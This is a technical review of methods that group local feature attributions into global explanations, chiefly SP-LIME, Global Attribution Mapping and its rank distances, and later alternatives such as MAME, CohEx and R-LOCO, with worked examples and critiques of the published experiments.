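An analyst can report several explanations, each typical of some of the rows, instead of a single ranking. This requires choosing which of the thousands of explanations to report and working out how many rows each one represents. GAM selects the explanations and counts the rows each represents, whereas SP-LIME, the older procedure, only selects them.

### SP-LIME

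Ribeiro and colleagues designed SP-LIME (the letters stand for submodular pick) for a person who has time to read only B explanations. It starts from the LIME weights Wⱼ(k) of every word j in every document k, and from the importance score Iⱼ, the square root of the word's summed absolute weights. A set V of documents has the coverage

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ × 1[Wⱼ(k) ≠ 0 for at least one k in V],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is thus the total importance of all the words that the reader will see in at least one explanation. The aim is to find the set of at most B documents with the highest coverage.

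Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so SP-LIME builds a set greedily. It starts with the document that has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the one that raises coverage most until it has B documents. Coverage has diminishing returns, or is submodular, meaning that a document never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller part of that set. This guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage. Selecting for coverage also discourages repetition, because a document explained only by words the reader has already seen adds nothing.

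The choice of documents affects how useful the explanations are. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one Christianity-or-atheism classifier on raw posts and another on a cleaned version, then asked people on Mechanical Turk which would do better in the real world. The classifier trained on raw posts scored higher on the original test set (94 percent against 88.6) but lower on a new collection of web pages (57.3 percent against 69). Each person read explanations for six documents. People picked the better classifier more often when SP-LIME had chosen the documents than when they were chosen at random. In another experiment, workers read ten explanations at a time and deleted words they thought would not generalise. The retrained classifiers improved more when SP-LIME had chosen the documents.

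Coverage depends only on whether a word appears in an explanation, so a weight of 0.001 counts as much as a weight of 0.5. This does little harm for text, because LIME usually keeps only the top few words of each document. In a table where most columns get some weight, the first few picks cover nearly every column. In the switch example, any row in which A and B differ has non-zero attributions for all three features. One such row gives full coverage and further picks add none, so the procedure does not favour showing one row with G = 0 and another with G = 1.

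Ibrahim and colleagues raised a different objection, that SP-LIME doesn't show what proportion of the population each explanation represents. A reader who gets six explanations cannot tell whether one of them is typical of half the population or of three unusual documents.

### Attributions as weighted rankings

GAM sorts all the local attributions into K groups and reports one real attribution from each, together with the group's size. *Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) and neural networks*, a plain-language account by Ibrahim, Louie and Modarres, uses the example of a model that diagnoses flu, where headache and fatigue might be the useful symptoms for some patients, and fever and sneezing for others.

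Capital One's released software package, *GAM (Global Attribution Mapping)*, takes a file of local attributions, the name of a distance measure and the number of groups. The method never runs the model, so the attributions can come from LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients or any other technique that gives every feature a number. Any errors in the attributions carry over into the groups.

GAM first turns each attribution into shares. If φᵢ is the attribution of feature i in some row, its share is

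π_w(i) = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|,

so the shares in every row add up to 1. The largest share gets rank 1, the next largest rank 2, and so on; π(i) is the rank of feature i. Ibrahim and colleagues call the result a weighted conjoined ranking. "Conjoined" means that every feature appears in every ranking, in the same column. That is also why they restrict the method to features with a fixed meaning, such as income or age. Pixel 312 may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next.

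The shares are meant to keep differences in scale from determining the groups. NormLIME uses the same shares for a similar reason. But the division also removes information about how large the attributions were. A row whose output is almost exactly average may have SHAP values of 0.002 and 0.001, which become 0.67 and 0.33 and count as much as a row with values of 20 and 10. If the local method adds sampling noise, as LIME does, some of these shares will be mostly noise.

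### The two rank distances

To group the rankings, GAM needs a number for how far apart any two of them are. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two choices. For attributions π and σ, the weighted Kendall distance is

d(π, σ) = Σ wᵢwⱼ × 1[π and σ put i and j in opposite orders], with wᵢ = π_w(i) × σ_w(i),

where the sum runs over all pairs of features. Each pair whose order differs costs the product of four shares, two from each attribution. A swap between two features that both rows rely on is expensive, while a swap between two minor features costs next to nothing.

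The weighted Spearman distance looks at one feature at a time:

d(π, σ) = Σ π_w(i) × σ_w(i) × (π(i) − σ(i))².

A feature that moves from rank 1 to rank 3 adds four times as much to the distance as one that moves a single place, before scaling by each feature's two shares. In both formulas, a feature with a share of zero in either row adds nothing.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend the Spearman distance when there are many features or samples, partly because it is faster to compute. With d features, the Kendall distance compares d(d − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 features, whereas the Spearman distance mostly requires sorting, which takes roughly d log d steps. This saves time when there are many features, but not when there are many rows, because either distance has to be computed for every pair of rows, which is about 50 million pairs for 10,000 rows.

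Their other reason is that Kendall distances tend to be smaller, which makes differences less pronounced. This shouldn't matter much, because the clustering depends only on which of several distances is smallest, and multiplying them all by ten wouldn't change which one that is. They say an advantage of Kendall is that it converges faster as an estimate of correlation. That is useful with a growing sample but has little bearing on comparing two fixed lists of shares.

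### Grouping with K-medoids

The clustering algorithm is K-medoids. A medoid is the member of a cluster with the smallest total distance to the other members, so it is always a real row and not an average. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw K attributions at random as the first medoids.
2. Assign every attribution to its nearest medoid.
3. In each cluster, try every member as the medoid and keep the one with the smallest total distance to the rest.
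4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, or for a set number of rounds.

Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that a round of medoid updates takes on the order of n(n − K)² steps for n rows and K clusters, or about a billion steps for 1,000 rows and three clusters. That looks too high for the algorithm they describe, because GAM computes the table of distances once, in advance, and each round then adds up at most n² entries from it. On a large dataset, the table is the main constraint, since doubling the rows quadruples both the time to fill it and the memory to hold it.

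The analyst chooses K. More groups give a finer picture and more to read. As a starting point, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the silhouette score, which for one row is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the row's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the row sits well inside its cluster, and a negative score means that it would fit better elsewhere. One runs the clustering for several values of K and keeps the K with the highest average score.

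For each cluster, GAM outputs the medoid, the number of rows, and a list of those rows. The package's documentation shows a toy example with 100 people, in which height accounts for most of the attribution for 90 of them and body weight for the other 10. The list of rows is perhaps the most useful part, because the analyst can look them up to find what they have in common. GAM doesn't do this itself, whereas the decision tree in SHAP's software describes each group by a rule on the features.

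Ibrahim and colleagues also use a cluster's size to measure how much its medoid explains, but size is a rough measure at best. Every row has to join a cluster, however far away the nearest medoid is, so a large cluster may be a tight group or a collection of rows that fit no cluster well. The average distance to the medoid would help to tell these apart, and calculating it takes almost no extra computation once the table exists.

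K-means, the most common clustering algorithm, treats attributions as plain vectors. A vector of shares contains the weights and determines the ranks, so the paper's claim that K-means ignores this information is overstated. A rank distance puts more emphasis on order. It changes when two features trade places, but not when the shares change and the order stays the same. Whether that emphasis helps depends on the data, and the results in the switch example are mixed.

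### GAM on the switch example

With exact SHAP values as input, normalising leaves only four different patterns:

| Rows | Portion of population | Share of A | Share of B | Share of G | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 0, A and B equal | 37.5% | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | A, B, G |
| G = 0, A and B differ | 37.5% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | A, G, B |
| G = 1, A and B equal | 12.5% | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | B, A, G |
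| G = 1, A and B differ | 12.5% | 0.214 | 0.357 | 0.429 | G, B, A |

The Spearman distance between the two patterns with G = 0 is 0.0125. All of it comes from B, which drops from second to third and adds 0.125 × 0.1 × 1² = 0.0125. A adds nothing because it ranks first in both patterns. G moves up one place but also adds nothing, because its share in one of the patterns is zero. The two patterns with G = 1 are 0.30 apart, and the distances between a pattern with G = 0 and one with G = 1 range from 0.41 to 0.75.

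For K = 2, the grouping with the smallest total distance therefore puts the 75 percent of rows with G = 0 in one cluster and the 25 percent with G = 1 in the other. GAM recovers the smaller group, which the overall average hid, from the attributions alone.

The explanations it attaches to these clusters are less reliable. Each cluster contains two equally common patterns, which make equally good medoids, so in a finite sample the medoid is whichever pattern happens to occur more often. For the large cluster, the reported explanation will be either "A 87.5 percent, B 12.5 percent, G nothing" or "A 70 percent, G 20 percent, B 10 percent". The difference is larger for the small cluster, where G gets either no share or the largest share of the three. In about a quarter of samples, G will have a share of zero in both reported explanations. A reader would then conclude that the model ignores G,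 even though G decides which of the other two features the model outputs.

Averaging the shares within each cluster would avoid this. The averages for A, B and G are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.10 in the large cluster and 0.29, 0.49 and 0.21 in the small one, and they vary little from sample to sample. The drawback is that no actual row has those shares.

Kendall distances give the same two clusters but a worse tie. The distance between the two patterns with G = 1 is exactly 0, even though G ranks last in one and first in the other, because G's zero share in one pattern makes every penalty that involves G zero. The same happens with G = 0. Every member of a cluster is at distance 0 from every other member, so more data can't break the tie, and the medoid depends on the order in which the software goes through the rows.

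The two distances also lead to different values of K for the same model and SHAP values. With Spearman, the average silhouette score is 0.93 for two clusters, 0.99 for three and 1 for four, so the silhouette rule picks four, one for each pattern. That removes the ties and describes the population completely. With Kendall, the score is 1 for two clusters and falls if they are split further, so the rule picks two. Four clusters work so well here only because there are just four patterns. A table with thousands of distinct attributions has no such obvious choice of K.

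The random start can also lead to a poor grouping. Suppose we use Spearman distances and K = 2, and the two starting medoids are the two patterns with G = 0. The pattern (0.375, 0.625, 0) is slightly closer to the first medoid (0.41 versus 0.51), and the pattern (0.214, 0.357, 0.429) is slightly closer to the second (0.72 versus 0.75). Neither medoid moves, because each is the more common pattern in its cluster. The algorithm therefore stops after splitting the population in half by whether A and B agree, with more than three times the total distance of the best grouping. About 28 percent of random starts end this way. In another 31 percent, both starting medoids are copies of the same pattern, and the result depends on how the software handles ties. The usual solution is to run the clustering many times and keep the result with the smallest total distance. The published algorithm uses a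 single random start, so anyone who uses it should add the repeats.

Treating the shares as plain vectors, the rejected alternative, works as well as using ranks on this example if the clustering method is K-means. The best two-group solution is the same split between G = 0 and G = 1, and it gives the stable averages above. K-medoids with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between shares, does worse than ranks because the average distance is slightly lower for the split by whether A and B agree (0.246) than for the split by G (0.257).

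### Whether the distances are metrics

Ibrahim and colleagues state that both of their distances are metrics, and cite work by the statisticians Paul Lee and Philip Yu in support. A metric has to be symmetric, has to be zero only between identical points, and has to satisfy the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points never exceeds the length of a detour through a third. The Kendall distance of 0 between two different patterns in the switch example already breaks the second condition. The triangle inequality fails as well, and two features are enough to show it. Take three attributions:

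- p = (0.51, 0.49)
- q = (0.99, 0.01)
- r = (0.49, 0.51)

Both p and q rank the first feature highest, so their Kendall distance is 0. The order differs between q and r, with a penalty of (0.99 × 0.49) × (0.01 × 0.51), or about 0.0025. It also differs between p and r, with a penalty of (0.51 × 0.49) × (0.49 × 0.51), or about 0.0625. The total distance from p to r through q is therefore about 1/25 of the direct distance.

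The sizes of these distances are odder than the broken inequality. Both p and r divide the credit almost evenly, and most people would call them the same explanation. Yet the Kendall distance between them, 0.0625, is practically the largest that two attributions over two features can have. The attributions (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) are only 0.0001 apart, even though they give almost all the credit to different features.

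The Spearman version has the same fault. The distance between the near-identical attributions p and r is 0.4998, which is longer than the detour of 0.4902 and close to the maximum of 0.5, while the distance between the two opposite attributions is about 0.02. Manhattan distance gives the expected results, 0.04 for the near-identical pair and 1.96 for the opposite pair.

The distance can violate the triangle inequality because its weights depend on which two rankings are being compared. Piek and Petrov (2024), in *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance*, prove that a weighted Kendall distance obeys the inequality when each pair of features has one fixed, non-negative weight. Their proof shows why the weight has to be fixed. If two rankings order a pair of features differently, any third ranking agrees with one of them and disagrees with the other, so the pair's weight counts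 once in the direct distance and once in the sum of the two distances to the third ranking. If the two rankings agree on the pair, its weight adds nothing to the direct distance and counts either zero or two times in the sum. Over all pairs, the sum is therefore at least as large as the direct distance, provided that each pair has the same weight in all three comparisons.

In GAM, a detour through q is shorter than the direct distance. The one disputed pair still adds to the detour's length, but much less, because q gives the second feature a share of only 0.01. Multiplying the two rows' shares was meant to make disagreements over important features add more to the distance. But the product is large only if both rows give the feature a large share, and two rows that disagree strongly about a feature can't both do that.

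The cited work does not support the claim for GAM's formulas. Qian and Yu (2019), in *Weighted Distance-Based Models for Ranking Data Using the R Package rankdist*, restate Lee and Yu's weighted Kendall distance, whose weights come from positions in one central ranking that stays the same for every comparison. Piek and Petrov's theorem covers that version when the weights are positive. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, likewise prove the inequality for a Kendall distance in which each element has its own fixed weight.

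For Spearman the claim fails even without weights. Lee and Yu, in the slides for their talk *Mixtures of Weighted Distance-Based Models for Ranking Data*, describe the squared Spearman distance as "a distance but not a metric". It can violate the triangle inequality. With three features, the distance from A, B, C to B, A, C is 2, and from B, A, C to B, C, A it is also 2, but from A, B, C directly to B, C, A it is 6, because squaring penalises A's one long move more than two short ones.

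K-medoids still runs without a metric, because it needs only a number for each pair of rows. Assigning rows to the nearest medoid and choosing a better medoid never increase the total distance, and there are finitely many ways to choose K medoids, so the procedure converges if ties are handled consistently. However, the usual interpretation of the clusters no longer holds. With a metric, two rows that are both close to a medoid must be fairly close to each other. Here, p and r can share q as their medoid, at distances of 0 and 0.0025, and still be almost as far apart as the formula allows.

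The medoid can also be unrepresentative of its cluster. Suppose a cluster has 100 rows, of which 50 equal p, 49 equal r and one equals q. This could happen in a larger table if the analyst asks for too few groups to separate p from r. The total Kendall distance to the other rows is about 3.1 for a row equal to p or r, but only 0.12 for q. GAM would therefore report q as the cluster's typical explanation, although q would be the outlier in a standard metric clustering. That explanation gives the first feature 99 percent of the credit, while the other 99 rows divide the credit almost evenly. GAM would also choose q with Spearman distances, though by a small margin.

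Fixed weights, such as each feature's average share over all rows, would restore the triangle inequality for the Kendall distance. But p and r would still be far apart, because any rank-based distance jumps when two features with nearly equal shares swap ranks. This matters most when several features have similar shares, and little when one feature clearly dominates each row. GAM users can easily check for the problem by comparing each reported medoid with the average shares in its cluster, since a large gap is a reason to distrust the medoid.

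### The loss of direction

GAM takes absolute values at the start, so its explanations show how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the output. Ibrahim and colleagues chose this to compare importance alone. Clustering could keep the signs, because it compares rows two at a time, so positive and negative values don't cancel as they do in averaging.

Dropping the signs does reduce the number of groups. The switch example has eight possible rows, each with its own signed SHAP values, and taking absolute values reduces them to four patterns. With signs, a clustering might well separate rows with A = +1 from rows with A = −1, and the analyst would learn only that the model gives high and low outputs.

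In other models, two groups differ only in the sign of a feature's effect. Suppose a model outputs A in the half of rows where a feature H equals 1, and −A in the half where H equals 0, with A and H independent and A again +1 or −1 with equal chance. The SHAP values of A and H are each half of the output in every row, so every row normalises to (0.5, 0.5). GAM can therefore find only one pattern, even though a higher A raises the output for half the population and lowers it for the other half. GAM could miss the difference between patients a drug helps and patients it harms in the same way. Raising K doesn't help, because all the distances between rows are zero.

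The file of local attributions still contains the original signs, and GAM's list of members shows which rows to look at. If the analyst plots A's signed attribution against A's value for the members of that single group, the points fall on two lines that slope in opposite directions.

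## Evidence for Global Attribution Mapping and later grouping methods

GAM's distances fail on cases constructed to expose their flaws, but such cases may be rare in real tabular data. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and two public datasets, and ran two user studies.

### Synthetic data with a known answer

Ibrahim and colleagues built a dataset with two features, A and B, and two classes. In one group of rows, A lies between 0 and 1 for class 1 and between 1 and 2 for class 2, while B is noise. In the other group, both features lie between 3 and 5, B separates the classes, and A is noise. A neural network with one hidden layer of four units reached 99 percent accuracy on this data. They then used LIME to compute local attributions for 2,000 test rows and chose two clusters based on the silhouette score.

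| True split | Cluster led by A | Shares in its medoid | Cluster led by B | Shares in its medoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 953 rows | A 0.93, B 0.07 | 1,047 rows | A 0.05, B 0.95 |
| 75/25 | 1,436 rows | A 0.94, B 0.06 | 564 rows | A 0.13, B 0.87 |

The cluster sizes are close to the true group sizes. In the uneven case, the count is 64 rows short of 1,500. That gap is more than three times what random sampling would typically produce, so some rows were probably assigned to the wrong cluster. Ibrahim and colleagues knew the correct group for every row but report only the totals.

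This experiment shows that LIME usually picks the right feature here, but it barely tests the clustering. Two features can be ranked in only two ways, and both of GAM's distances are zero between rows that rank them the same way. The best pair of clusters therefore always consists of the rows where A has the larger weight and the rows where B does, and its silhouette score is 1 whatever the data. Counting how often each feature comes first would give the same cluster sizes. The medoids' exact shares also mean little, because all members of a cluster qualify equally as its medoid.

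GAM did much worse on the balanced data with Integrated Gradients as input. The cluster sizes depended heavily on the baseline, and this dataset has no natural one. Ibrahim and colleagues searched a grid for a baseline where the network's output was within 0.005 of neutral. Even with that baseline, GAM put 610 rows in a cluster that gave A 89 percent of the credit and 1,390 in one that gave B 99 percent. With DeepLIFT, the cluster sizes and the shares of credit both varied greatly with the baseline.

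They present these runs as a demonstration that GAM works with any local technique. It does run with any of them, but a reader of the Integrated Gradients result would conclude that B matters for 70 percent of the population, when the true figure is 50 percent. The Integrated Gradients values are not necessarily wrong, since they describe a row's difference from the baseline rather than which feature separates the classes near that row.

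### Mushrooms and irises

The mushroom dataset has 23 categorical features, such as odor and cap shape, and the task is to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 4,784 mushrooms, again with about 99 percent accuracy. They computed attributions for 1,000 samples with DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LIME, and ran GAM on each method's attributions with the Spearman distance and three clusters.

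The clusters were similar enough that an analyst with a single averaged ranking would have missed fairly little. With DeepLIFT, spore-print color ranked first for 54 percent of the samples and odor for the rest, but on average 8 of the top 10 features were the same across the three clusters. With Integrated Gradients, the average was 7 of 10.

As a check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree classifier, on the same task and compared its built-in feature importances with GAM's. On average, 7 of the top 10 features matched. Two random lists of 10 from 23 features would share about 4.3 on average (10 × 10/23), and 7 or more about 3 percent of the time. The match is probably not luck, although the 3 percent applies to a single comparison and the 7 is an average over several overlapping ones.

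Agreement with XGBoost is weak evidence that GAM describes the network correctly. If two columns carry the same information, one model can rely on the first and the other on the second. Both models can be 99 percent accurate even though their correct attributions differ. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that equally good models can learn different interactions. The match could also come from the data, since any method that ranks columns related to poison highly will produce similar lists. And XGBoost gives one ranking for all mushrooms, so it can't show whether GAM's three groups are real.

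The Iris experiment is a better test of the grouping. The task is to distinguish three species of iris by the length and width of their petals and sepals. GAM grouped LIME attributions from a network that was 90 percent accurate, and its silhouette score was 0.95 for three clusters, compared with 0.65 for two and 0.78 for four. The three clusters matched the predicted species, with one exception. This is a clear success, but averaging the attributions separately for each predicted species would have given nearly the same groups without clustering.

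For reference, Ibrahim and colleagues fitted a logistic model for each species. The table pairs GAM's shares with the absolute logistic weights.

| Feature | Setosa: GAM | Setosa: logistic | Versicolor: GAM | Versicolor: logistic | Virginica: GAM | Virginica: logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Sepal width | 0.61 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
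| Petal length | 0.03 | 1.66 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| Petal width | 0.35 | 1.45 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 2.32 |

For virginica the two orders are identical, and for versicolor they differ only in which feature comes first. For setosa, GAM gives petal length a share of 0.03, while the logistic model gives it the largest weight of all. Ibrahim and colleagues mention this exception but still describe the weights as corresponding directly. Petal length and petal width are strongly correlated in irises, so the network may have used the width where the logistic model used both. Alternatively, LIME may have been wrong, or the medoid may have been an unusual member of its cluster. Comparing the medoid with the cluster's average shares would have shown whether it was unusual.

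### The user studies

Both user studies used applications for home-equity credit from FICO. For one, Ibrahim and colleagues took seven predictive features, added three columns of random noise, removed all the feature names and trained a network. They showed GAM's result as a bar chart to 55 workers on Mechanical Turk and asked them to remove the three least important features. The workers picked the noise columns in 94 percent of cases.

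Picking the three shortest bars is easy, so this mostly shows that GAM gave the noise columns short bars, which is a reasonable minimum for a global attribution. The study didn't compare GAM with another method, so it can't show that grouping helped.

The other study asked 55 credit-modelling practitioners whether GAM's or SP-LIME's explanation would let them improve the model more intuitively. They split almost evenly between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference. GAM's main advantage in principle is that it reports how many people each explanation represents. Credit modellers seem likely to find that useful, but the practitioners in this study did not favor GAM.

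Ibrahim and colleagues did not test GAM on SHAP or SmoothGrad values, or compare it with permutation importance. Their evidence therefore does not show whether GAM would find useful groups in SHAP values, which are now probably its most likely input.

Independent tests of GAM are hard to find, and there may be none. Reviews such as *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) and *Explainable deep learning in plant phenotyping* describe the method. Chan, Yuan and colleagues, some of whom also worked at Capital One, came closest to a replication in *SUBPLEX* (2020). They used almost the same synthetic design, with 10,000 rows, a random forest and LIME, but grouped the attributions with K-means. They then added 1,000 to 10,000 columns of random values to the attributions. K-means recovered the two groups much less accurately, unless they first compressed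 the attributions with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most.

GAM would probably have the same problem. A thousand small noise columns would together account for most of each row's shares, and their random ranks would dominate the distances. This matters for text or for tables with thousands of columns, but much less for a credit model with 20 columns.

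Researchers can now group attributions with standard clustering tools. For example, *Mapping Heterogeneity in Psychological Risk Among University Students Using Explainable Machine Learning* fits a Gaussian mixture model to the SHAP values of 130 students and identifies three groups. The model gives each student a probability of belonging to each group, which suits those who fall between two.

### Fitting the explanations and the groups together

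GAM takes finished attributions and never checks its medoids against the model. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, fit the explanations and the groups at the same time. Their method, MAME, gives every row i its own linear model with coefficients θᵢ, and in the simplest case minimises

Σᵢ Σ_z ψ(xᵢ, z) (f(z) − zᵀθᵢ)² + Σᵢ αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ + β Σ wᵢⱼ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂,

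where z runs over altered copies of row i. The first two terms are LIME's own objective, with ψ as the closeness weight. The last term charges for every difference between the explanations of two linked rows, and wᵢⱼ sets the strength of the link.

At β = 0, each row has its ordinary LIME explanation. As β rises, linked explanations move together and merge, until one explanation covers the whole population. The merges form a tree with local explanations as leaves and a global one at the root. The analyst can cut the tree at any level with a readable number of groups. Unlike GAM, MAME keeps the signs of the coefficients.

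MAME's groups depend heavily on which rows are linked. In their experiments on public data, Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the rows by the model's prediction and linked only neighbors in that order. Since rows merge only along links, every group has to be an unbroken range of predictions. That is sensible for dividing loan applicants into safe, doubtful and risky. But in the switch example, sorting by prediction mixes rows where G = 0 with rows where G = 1, so MAME with these links could not separate them. An analyst who suspects that G matters can link rows with the same value of G, but GAM finds that split without needing such links.

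Ramamurthy and colleagues compared MAME with SP-LIME and with Two Step, a baseline that clusters finished LIME explanations as GAM does, but with a different algorithm. Thirty data scientists, ten per method, saw four group explanations of a random forest trained on FICO's credit data. For each of ten applicants, they chose the most similar group and guessed the forest's predicted probability of repayment. Participants using MAME chose the right group about 7 times in 10, while those using the other two methods averaged fewer than 3, close to the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

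MAME users' guesses of the probability had a mean squared error of about 0.036, which corresponds to a typical error of 19 percentage points. Ramamurthy and colleagues call the mean squared error very low, but the users' accuracy is less impressive than MAME's advantage over the other methods.

"Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations" also compares each method's feature ranking with the random forest's built-in importances on five datasets. This is a fairer test than GAM's comparison with XGBoost because the importances come from the same model that is being explained. MAME's ranking was closest to the forest's on four datasets, usually by a small margin. On credit data, its rank correlation was 0.69, against 0.66 for LIME and 0.65 for Two Step. On the fifth dataset, Waveform, Two Step did much better than MAME, with a correlation of 0.53 against 0.30.

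In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) group rows without comparing attributions. They treat each local explanation as a small predictive model and measure its error on every row, not just the row it came from. A greedy algorithm then picks the few explanations that together best reproduce the original model, and they assign each row to the one that predicts it most accurately. They report that as few as five explanations can be enough.

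Suppose the local explanations in the switch example are "the output is A" and "the output is B". The first is right in 87.5 percent of rows, because A and B agree in half of the rows where G = 1. At least one of the two is right in every row. But both fit when A and B agree, so half of all rows have no definite group, and neither explanation mentions G.

### Local attributions contain information from outside the group

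SHAP credits A in rows where the output is B because its attributions also reflect the rest of the population, and clustering doesn't remove that effect. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, make this objection to any method that computes local attributions once and groups them afterwards. They argue that if two models behave identically within a group and differently outside it, the group's explanation should be the same for both.

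Their method, CohEx, starts with random groups and recomputes the local attributions in each, using only that group's rows as the background data. It then regroups the rows and repeats. In the switch example, suppose one group holds exactly the rows with G = 0 and the other holds those with G = 1. In the first group the model outputs A, so A's SHAP value becomes a and the other two become 0. In the second, B gets all the attribution. G gets zero in both because it never varies within either group. Its influence appears only in how the groups are defined, so an analyst who reports the attributions without the group definitions will leave G out.

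Meng and colleagues tested for leaks by randomly changing a model's outputs outside a group and measuring how far the group's explanation moved. For SHAP values of a model that predicts bicycle rentals, the explanation moved by 0.50 with CohEx and by 2.5 to 3.6 with three other grouping methods, which did not include GAM. But CohEx's groups were unstable. When it was rerun on the same data, the groups had an average agreement of 44 percent, where 0 means chance and 100 means identical, while a tree-based method scored 100. For anyone who plans to name the groups, this instability is probably a bigger problem than the leak.

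### R-LOCO: grouping by loss

Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out Covariates), groups rows by how much worse the prediction gets without each feature. It avoids the leak because it does not use local attributions.

Part of their case concerns v(S), the quantity whose changes SHAP adds up. If v(S) is the variance that a set of features explains, a larger value means better prediction, and adding a feature can never lower it. In local SHAP, v(S) is an expected output, and a larger value is neither better nor worse, so positive and negative changes can cancel for a feature that clearly affects the prediction. They also tested LIME's neighborhood width on a random forest trained on German credit data, and halving the width changed the sign of 20 percent of the coefficients.

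R-LOCO works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the features, then another without feature j, for every j.
2. For each row, record Δⱼ, the loss without feature j minus the loss with it.
3. Cluster the rows by their lists (Δ₁, …, Δ_d).
4. Average each Δⱼ within each cluster. These averages are the attributions for every row in the cluster.
5. Assign a new row to the cluster whose members are closest to it in feature values.

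Averaging Δⱼ over all rows instead would give LOCO, the global measure. The formula for step 5 sums the distances from a new row to a cluster's members, which would assign most new rows to the smallest cluster, so the average distance is presumably intended.

For the switch example with squared error, the best prediction without A is GB, without B it is (1 − G)A, and without G it is 0.75A + 0.25B. The loss differences are then:

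| Rows | Portion of population | Δ for A | Δ for B | Δ for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 0, A and B equal | 37.5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G = 0, A and B differ | 37.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| G = 1, A and B equal | 12.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G = 1, A and B differ | 12.5% | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |

A gets exactly zero wherever the output is B. Averaged over the rows with G = 1, the scores are 0 for A, 1 for B and 1.125 for G, so G also keeps its attribution. The zero for A describes the model better than SHAP's 0.375.

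K-means with K = 2 doesn't find those groups. The value 2.25 is so far from the others that the best two clusters are the last line of the table and all the other lines (an average squared distance of 0.23, against 0.33 for the split by G). With K = 3, K-means keeps the rows with G = 0 together and gives each of the other two patterns its own cluster, so no cluster mixes the two values of G.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this. They assume that the features are independent and that the model follows a different linear formula in each region. If a cluster lies entirely within one region, the attributions of features that don't define the regions then depend only on that region's formula. The error grows in proportion to the share of rows in the wrong cluster, so using too many clusters should do less harm than using too few.

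### Experiments with R-LOCO

Their synthetic tests use three models with independent features. One outputs X₁ + X₂ or X₃ + X₄ depending on the sign of X₆. Another has the same structure with squares and square roots, and the last has two switches and products of features. The score is the share of truly active features among a method's top k, where k is the number of active features and the switches don't count. The results are averages over 50 runs:

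| Method | Linear | Non-linear | Two switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering on feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO, one ranking for all rows | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

In the linear model, K-means scored between 96 and 98 percent whether it used 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters. With two switches, it scored between 57 and 64 percent. The gap between R-LOCO and the version given the true regions suggests that finding the groups is the hard part. Amoukou and Brunel fitted a decision tree to the linear model's clusters, and its first split was on the sign of X₆, as it should be. When they clustered on feature values instead, the first split was on X₅, which the model ignores.

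The comparison with SHAP is less convincing. The 41 percent for the linear model looks too low, given SHAP coefficients of 0.75 for active features and 0.25 for inactive ones. With values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the experiment, exact SHAP should score about 80 percent. Most of the remaining errors come from active features with values near zero. SHAP assigns them small attributions because they add little to that prediction, while the scoring counts them as fully active.

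R-LOCO has an advantage because it averages over a group, and SHAP would also benefit from this averaging. Within the true regions, mean absolute SHAP is 0.375 for active features and 0.125 for inactive ones, so grouped SHAP would score 100 percent. The synthetic tests support grouping, but they don't show that grouping by loss differences works better than grouping by SHAP values, because they don't include grouped SHAP.

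Amoukou and Brunel compared R-LOCO with grouped SHAP values on two real datasets, Diabetes and California housing, using XGBoost models. They clustered the SHAP values with the same algorithm that R-LOCO uses and averaged them within each group. Then they replaced each row's top features with zeros and measured how much the error rose. On Diabetes, R-LOCO did best, and grouped SHAP did no better than ordinary SHAP. On California housing, R-LOCO did best for the top three features, and another regional method did slightly better beyond that.

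They conclude that SHAP values contain too little information to identify a model's regions. Two datasets are weak evidence for that, and the test favors R-LOCO because it measures error, which R-LOCO's scores are based on. GAM also recovered the two regions of the switch example from SHAP values alone. Still, this is the most direct evidence available on whether to group by loss or by attribution, and it supports grouping by loss.

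R-LOCO, SHAP and LIME take similar computing time overall. On the California housing dataset, R-LOCO took 33.5 seconds, nearly all of it for training, while SHAP took 20.7 and LIME 34.7. Once trained, R-LOCO explains new rows almost instantly.

R-LOCO's use of retrained models also changes what it explains. It needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so it can be used without access to the original model. But if those outputs are the true targets, the scores show which features help predict the target and don't depend on the original model. To explain a particular model, the analyst has to use that model's predictions as the outputs, as Amoukou and Brunel did in their synthetic tests.

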